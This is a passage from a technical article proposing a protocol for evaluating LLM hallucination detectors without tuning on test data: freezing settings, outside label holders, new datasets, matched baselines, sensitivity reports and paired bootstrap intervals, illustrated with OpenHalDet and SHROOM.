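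A recently published dataset can contain old questions. TRIVIA+ appeared in 2026 with new answers and labels, but its questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three other datasets published between 2016 and 2020. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that websites and other datasets quickly copy new questions, and that even datasets with restricted access can leak indirectly. A team that wants to reuse its questions next year therefore has to keep them private.

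Testing on a new answering model shows whether the detector's settings carry over. Janiak and colleagues' results suggest that we can't assume they will. With the judge's labels, perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.725 on Llama's answers and 0.570 on Mistral's. But a newer model's training data is usually more recent, so it is more likely than its predecessor's to include an old test set. Testing a new model on old questions is therefore a poor way to find out whether memorization affected the results.

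Testing on a new domain shows whether a detector works on the kind of text a user has. Scores can change a lot even within one dataset. On TRIVIA+, the F1 of SelfCheckGPT was 0.739 when the supplied documents had fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.508 when they had more than 5,000, while a plain judge fell from 0.712 to 0.621. Ren and colleagues moved further from the usual trivia questions by using 800 replies from real conversations. Of these, 31.4% contained a hallucination, as did 60.0% of the replies to questions about mathematics and numbers. The domain is new for most detectors, but the conversations date from 2023 and come from a published collection, so current models may well have been trained on them.

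Changing all three at once comes closest to real use, but a poor result could then have several causes. Researchers can also test the old model on new questions and the new model on old ones to tell whether the detector relied on memorised questions or on settings that suited one model.

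## How to freeze, run and report an untuned evaluation

As of October 2026, there seems to be no accepted standard for showing that researchers evaluated a hallucination detector without tuning it. The six steps below are a proposal based on practices from shared tasks, in which organisers test many teams' systems on the same hidden data, and from medicine, where researchers register a trial's main outcome before treating the first patient.

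Suppose a team's detector uses the activations of a model's middle layer. The team developed it on TriviaQA questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B and now wants to publish a score that readers won't attribute to tuning.

### Step 1: Write out the claim

The team writes the sentences it hopes to publish, leaving blanks only for the results: "With the settings we published on 2 March, our detector has an AUROC of __ on short factual questions from datasets A and B, answered by models C and D. This is __ higher than perplexity's AUROC, with a 95% interval from __ to __."

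Writing the claim down in advance stops the team from changing it after seeing the results. If the detector does well on dataset A and badly on B, a team with no written claim can present A as the main result and mention B under limitations. Writing the claim takes about an hour, though the team may later have to publish a disappointing result. Readers can spot a breach by checking whether the datasets, models, baseline and measure in the paper match those in the original claim.

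### Step 2: Publish the code, settings and labelling rule

The team then freezes the detector by depositing its files in a public archive that records the deposit date. Dates in the team's own code repository are weaker evidence because the owner can alter them. The deposit contains the code, the completed settings form, the names of the test datasets and answering models, the random seeds and the labelling rule, including how to treat refusals.

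A team that isn't ready to release its code can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the files. Changing even one character in a file gives a different hash, so readers can later check that the released files are the original ones.

The freeze rules out later changes to the layer, the threshold, the direction of the score or the labelling rule. It takes a few days of tidying up, and the team can no longer correct mistakes without disclosing them. If the program crashes before producing any scores, the team can repair it and record the change. If the team finds a bug after seeing the results, it should report both the frozen run and the corrected one, but only the frozen run supports the original claim. Someone could detect a breach by running the deposited code on the published answers and comparing the scores with those reported.

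### Step 3: Give the test labels to someone else

A dated deposit doesn't show what the team did before that date. If the test set is public, the team could have tried dozens of versions on it and frozen the best one. Someone outside the team should therefore hold the labels, receive a file of detector scores and compute the AUROC. The organisers of a shared task or a colleague in another research group can do this.

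Labelling the answers last is safer still, because nobody can tune a detector on labels that don't exist yet. The team writes new questions, has the models answer them and deposits the detector's scores. People or a judge model label the answers only after that, without seeing the scores.

Labelling takes the most work. If three people each check 400 answers, they make 1,200 judgements. Readers can't easily detect a leak, but the label holder can publish a log of every request for a score. If the holder works closely with the team, readers have to trust that nothing leaked.

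### Step 4: Run once on new datasets and models

The test should use datasets and answering models that played no part in development, so the team in the example would have to avoid both TriviaQA and Llama-3.1-8B. Otherwise, the score could be inflated by settings that suit only the development data. Running the test only once prevents the team from repeating it until they get a lucky score. If a detector samples answers at random, its score varies slightly between runs, so its developers can declare five runs in advance and report the average.

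The main drawback is that the score will often be lower than on familiar data. Computing time is seldom a good reason to skip this step. When Li and colleagues timed detectors on a small Llama model, 100 answers took 4.5 seconds with perplexity and 444 seconds with semantic entropy, which needs five extra answers per question. At those rates, 2,000 answers would take 90 seconds with perplexity and about two and a half hours with semantic entropy.

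To look for a breach of the freeze, readers can search earlier drafts and old versions of the code for mentions of the supposedly new datasets. Contamination tests can help check whether the questions were in the models' training data.

### Step 5: Treat the baselines the same way

The team puts each baseline in the same deposit, with its own settings form. Each baseline scores the same answers as the team's detector, and the label holder evaluates it with the same labels. If the team compared 200 versions of its own detector on development data, it should run a search of the same size for each baseline. Otherwise it should use published defaults for every detector, including its own.

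This step prevents the team from reporting a lead that comes from tuning only one side of the comparison. It can take more staff time than any other step, because old research code often needs repair. Signs that the team did not follow it include an empty form for a baseline, or a baseline score well below what other groups get with the same model and data.

### Step 6: Report every run

The team reports every run since the freeze, including failures, and gives results for every dataset and model in the original claim. It also states roughly how many versions it tried during development. The list of runs stops the team from dropping inconvenient results and takes up a page or two in an appendix. A breach would be visible if the label holder's log had more entries than the list, or if a dataset named in the deposit was missing from the paper.

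### How OpenHalDet chose its settings

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, already provides part of steps 4 and 5. All its detectors score the same answers, written by four main models, and those that need extra samples use the same five per question. Li and colleagues apply each detector's rules the same way throughout, instead of choosing a layer by hand for each dataset. The code is public.

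The benchmark also marks which detectors need no training, which need calibration or fitting, and which need supervised adaptation. For four detectors, the marks don't fully show how Li and colleagues used answer labels.

| Detector | Mark in the overview | Use of answer labels in the detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| MIND | Unsupervised | Trains a classifier on answers labelled correct or hallucinated |
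| SEP | Supervised by semantic entropy | Trains a classifier on the same labels |
| CCS | Unsupervised | Uses labels to choose the direction of the score |
| HaloScope | Fitted to provisional labels | Uses true labels to choose the number of directions, the direction of the score and the cut-off |

All these labels come from the training portion, so they don't inflate the test scores, but they matter to anyone comparing label-free detectors. MIND has the highest average AUROC of all the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.755, and a reader who relied on the overview could call it the best unsupervised detector. But Li and colleagues trained it on labelled answers because, they explain, its original way of making labels was tied to one setting.

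The direction of the score is a more serious problem, because setting it involves the test labels. Li and colleagues write, when describing their confidence intervals, that they fix the direction on the full test set, using the same rule as for the main results. The per-dataset results are consistent with this, since none of the over 1,100 AUROCs is below 0.5.

The effect is larger on small test sets. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 33 test answers, apparently 10 of one class and 23 of the other. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a useless detector whose direction was chosen from the test labels would average an AUROC of about 0.59 on HumanEval and about 0.51 on TriviaQA, which has 1,964 test answers. Strong detectors are hardly affected, because their direction is clear in advance. Li and colleagues could remove the problem by fixing each direction from theory or from the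 training labels and recomputing the results.

The benchmark also shows why baselines need settings forms. Its version of EigenScore averages the activations over all the saved tokens of an answer, and uses five answers at a temperature of 1.0. Chen and colleagues, who designed EigenScore, used the last token of ten answers at 0.5. The layer differs too. By default, the benchmark uses the last layer it has saved, which depends on another setting. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their versions may not match the original configurations, so EigenScore's average of 0.651 on Llama-3.2-3B may not hold for the original.

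By contrast, they give a clear reason for changing the entailment model in semantic entropy. The usual DeBERTa model wouldn't run in their software, so they used RoBERTa. This may have changed the score, but the reason had nothing to do with test results. A settings form should record the change and its reason in the same way.

OpenHalDet doesn't provide step 3, because its questions and reference answers are public and the developers of a new detector can tune on them. It could still test detectors frozen before it appeared, but most of its questions come from older datasets such as TriviaQA and would not be new.

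### How SHROOM handled repeated submissions

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a shared task in which 42 teams tried to detect hallucinations. The data were 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or define words. Five people judged each output, and the majority decided the label. Teams could develop their detectors on 1,000 labelled outputs, and the organisers withheld the labels of the other 3,000 for the test.

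The organisers also hid all scores until the three-week test period ended, so teams could not use the score of one submission to adjust the next. This implements step 3 well.

The weakness was in the ranking, because each team could submit up to 50 sets of predictions and the organisers ranked it by its best one. This is oracle selection, even though the organisers did the selecting. Teams that submitted more often tended to rank higher, and the correlations on the two tracks had absolute values between 0.44 and 0.58. Mickus and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the submissions were random. Another possible explanation is that teams that worked harder also submitted more.

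Each track had about 1,500 test outputs, so an accuracy of 0.81 has a standard error of 0.010. If a team's submissions are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best score out of 50 will overstate the team's accuracy by about 0.007. With eight submissions, roughly the average per team, the overstatement is about 0.005. On the track where teams knew which model had written each output, the top seven teams were within 0.012 of one another, so their order could depend a good deal on how many submissions each team made.

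Disagreement over the labels may also have affected the order. The five judges split three to two on about 30% of outputs. A system that guessed on these and was right on all the others would have an accuracy of 0.85, and the best score on either track was 0.847.

Organisers can fix the ranking problem by asking each team to name one main submission before the deadline. Each team's other submissions can still appear in the results as a sensitivity check.

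SHROOM's baseline may come closer to an untuned evaluation than the competing systems. The organisers slightly adapted a prompt that Manakul and colleagues had published in 2023 for SelfCheckGPT and gave it to a Mistral model. The baseline's accuracy was 0.697 on one track and 0.745 on the other, compared with 0.593 and 0.633 for always answering "not a hallucination". Most of the prompt's wording predates the test labels, so nobody could have written it to fit them. But the organisers had access to the labels when they chose the Mistral model, and they don't report whether they tried others.

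Anyone can get most of the benefit of a freeze with little work by running an older detector on newer data, as long as they don't adjust the detector along the way. If researchers published its complete code and settings in 2023, a dataset created in 2025 could not have influenced their choices.

### New test data from later editions

The SHROOM organisers released their data, including the annotations, so other researchers can now check the labels but can also tune on them. Once a test set is public, it can no longer serve as a hidden test.

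The organisers dealt with this by creating new data for later editions. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, which covers 14 languages and asks teams to mark the hallucinated parts of a text. It drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams, or about 61 per team, though the number of languages accounts for at least some of the increase. According to ODESIA, a Spanish portal for language benchmarks, the raw annotations are public, as are the scripts that generated the outputs and the code for the annotation and submission pages. Readers can therefore examine how the organisers made the labels.

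*SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) uses text about scientific publications in nine languages, including Bengali and Telugu. A team that froze a detector after the 2024 task could run it unchanged on this data. A good result would be much stronger evidence than another high score on the 2024 test set, because the domain and most of the languages would be new.

### What a visible score can give away

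Some contests show teams a score after every submission. Suppose a test has 1,500 answers, half of them hallucinated, and a team submits 50 sets of random guesses. The team reverses every set that scores below 50%, then takes a majority vote over all 50 sets for each answer. The result will be about 56% accurate on this test, although the team has no detector. If the scores had stayed hidden and the organisers had taken the best of the 50 sets, that set would have been about 53% accurate.

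In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout to limit this kind of leak. The researchers have their own development data, and a program keeps the test data. For each version they submit, the program does the following:

1. It computes the version's score on both sets of data.
2. If the two scores roughly agree, it returns the development score, which the researchers already know.
3. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, it returns the test score with a little random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
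4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a tolerance of 0.02, if a version scores 0.75 in development and 0.74 on the test, the program returns the development score, 0.75. If a version scores 0.80 in development and 0.74 on the test, the program returns a number close to 0.74, and the researchers learn that they have overfitted. The program also adds noise to the tolerance so that they can't work out the exact test score by submitting many similar versions.

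Dwork and colleagues proved that the replies remain accurate over a very large number of submissions, provided that few of them count against the budget. The basic guarantee covers averages over single answers, such as accuracy. AUROC compares pairs of answers, so extending the guarantee to it would require adapting the method.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, is simpler. It shows a new score only when that score beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds what it shows. With a step of 0.01, five submissions might look like this:

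| Submission | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual test score | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.716 | 0.709 | 0.727 |
| Score shown | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The team can't see that the second version was slightly better than the first, so it can't build on small gains that are probably accidental. Blum and Hardt also describe a variant they call parameter-free, which works out the step from the data.

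Both methods keep the reported score close to the true one, though a study mentioned earlier found severe overfitting in small samples even under the Ladder. Neither method makes an evaluation free of tuning. A team that learns from the Ladder that layer 12 works best on trivia gets a fairly accurate score for that layer, but has still used the test labels to choose it. These methods belong in the development phase, before the freeze. For the final test, allowing one submission is simpler.

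### The sensitivity report

A frozen run gives the score for one set of settings. A user may have to change some of them, for example because a new model has a different number of layers. A sensitivity report shows how much such changes affect the score. Before the test, the researchers declare a default and a range of other settings. After the main run, the label holder scores all of them, and the paper reports the default score along with the median, worst and best.

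Suppose the holder tests two detectors, each with three layer rules and three sample counts, which makes nine settings.

| | Declared default | Median | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Detector B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Detector A's results support the claim "with the published settings, the AUROC was 0.74 on this data". They don't support the claim that settings hardly matter, because a user who picked a bad combination would get 0.58. Detector B's results do support that claim over the declared range, although its default score is lower. A is the better choice for a user who can apply its published default to similar questions and models, but B is safer for a user who has to adapt the settings and has no labels to check the result.

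A's default is also only 0.02 below its best setting, although its scores vary by 0.18. With a freeze, this is mild evidence that the rule behind the default is a good one. It is only mild because, even if the default is second best of the nine, a setting picked at random would be in the top two 22% of the time. The same result would look suspicious without a freeze, because tuning on the test data would also produce a score near the top of the range.

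The researchers have to declare the range beforehand because otherwise they could make any detector look stable. If A's developers reported only the three settings closest to the default, readers might see scores from 0.73 to 0.76.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* gives part of a sensitivity report for trained probes. The average AUROC over three models and three datasets was 0.941 with the middle layer and 0.952 with the best layer for each combination of model and dataset. Averaging the predictions of several layers, chosen by cross-validation inside the training data, gave 0.954. None of these results comes from an untuned detector, because the probes need labels, but choosing the layer by a fixed rule lowered the average AUROC by only about 0.01 here. A full sensitivity report would also include the median and the worst layer.

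The extra computation is often small. In the timings by Li and colleagues, semantic entropy took 444 seconds per 100 answers, and a detector that needed the same samples but almost no further work took 435. So once the samples exist, trying another entailment model should take roughly 10 seconds per 100 answers.

### An interval for the lead over a baseline

Detector A's default beats B's by 0.03, but the lead could be luck. A paired bootstrap estimates how much it would vary from one test set to another:

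1. Draw a random sample of the hallucinated answers, with replacement, until it is as large as the original group. Do the same for the correct answers. Some answers will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute both detectors' AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

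The method is paired because both detectors score the same answers in every sample. If a sample contains many easy answers, both AUROCs rise, so the difference between them changes less.

For detectors A and B, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a good estimate of the bootstrap result. With 200 hallucinated and 200 correct answers, the standard errors are 0.025 and 0.026. If the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the interval for A's lead runs from about −0.01 to 0.07. This includes zero, so the team can't claim that A is better. With 4,000 answers, the interval would run from about 0.016 to 0.044, and the team could make that claim. Ignoring the pairing in the smaller test would give a needlessly wide interval, from −0.04 to 0.10.

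When several answers concern the same document, the program should draw whole documents instead of single answers. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow, because answers about one document tend to be right or wrong together.

Li and colleagues publish bootstrap intervals for individual detectors. These are useful, but they aren't enough to tell whether one detector outperforms another, because two detectors' intervals can overlap even when one is clearly better on the same answers.

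Their results also show that an interval for one dataset may not cover the score on another. On Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.831 on TriviaQA, with an interval from 0.813 to 0.849, but an AUROC of 0.558 on TruthfulQA. The interval describes only how the score might vary with other TriviaQA questions. A paper that makes a claim about several datasets should therefore report the lead on each one, as well as the average.

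### Designers who know past results

A critic could object that nothing is untuned, since almost every detector builds on ideas that somebody has already tried on labelled answers.

The protocol allows designers to use what they learned from earlier work. That knowledge may make the detector better, and a better detector deserves a higher score. Medical researchers, too, usually test a drug because earlier experiments were promising. Registering the trial lets readers check that the researchers didn't switch to a different outcome after seeing the patients' results. In the same way, readers of a detector paper can check what the team did from the freeze onward.

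The objection is stronger when a team tests on a dataset whose labels already shaped the earlier work. Testing on new datasets addresses this problem but a dated deposit does not, so step 4 may matter more than step 2 for a detector based on published work.

### Wordings for different amounts of evidence

Few teams will manage all six steps, and a reviewer needn't insist on them. The paper's wording should match what the team did.

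| What the team did | Wording a reviewer could accept |
|---|---|
| Fitted no weights, but compared settings on the test data | "We fitted no weights. We chose the layer using test results, so a user should expect a lower AUROC." |
| Chose settings on development data | "We chose all settings on 100 labelled answers from the same dataset and did not use the test labels." |
| Fixed the settings in advance, but kept no dated record | "We fixed all settings before scoring the test answers. We have no dated record of this." |
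| Published the settings first, then used a public test set | "We published all settings on 2 March and ran the detector once after that. The test labels were already public." |
| Completed all six steps | "We published all settings on 2 March. Another group held the test labels and scored the detector once, on datasets and models that we had not used in development." |

The last three rows describe tuning-free evaluations, in which the researchers fixed every setting before they saw any test label or score. The rows differ in how much a reader has to take on trust.

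Calling a detector parameter-free is a claim about the method rather than the evaluation, so the freeze alone can't support it. If the detector has settings that hardly matter, the team could write, "Over nine settings that we declared in advance, the AUROC stayed between 0.69 and 0.72." Of detectors A and B, only B's developers could write this.

Each existing evaluation setup needs its own wording. A team that entered SHROOM could write, "The organisers held the test labels. We report the best of our eight submissions." An accurate statement for perplexity in OpenHalDet could be, "We used the same formula for every dataset and used the test answers to choose the direction of the score."
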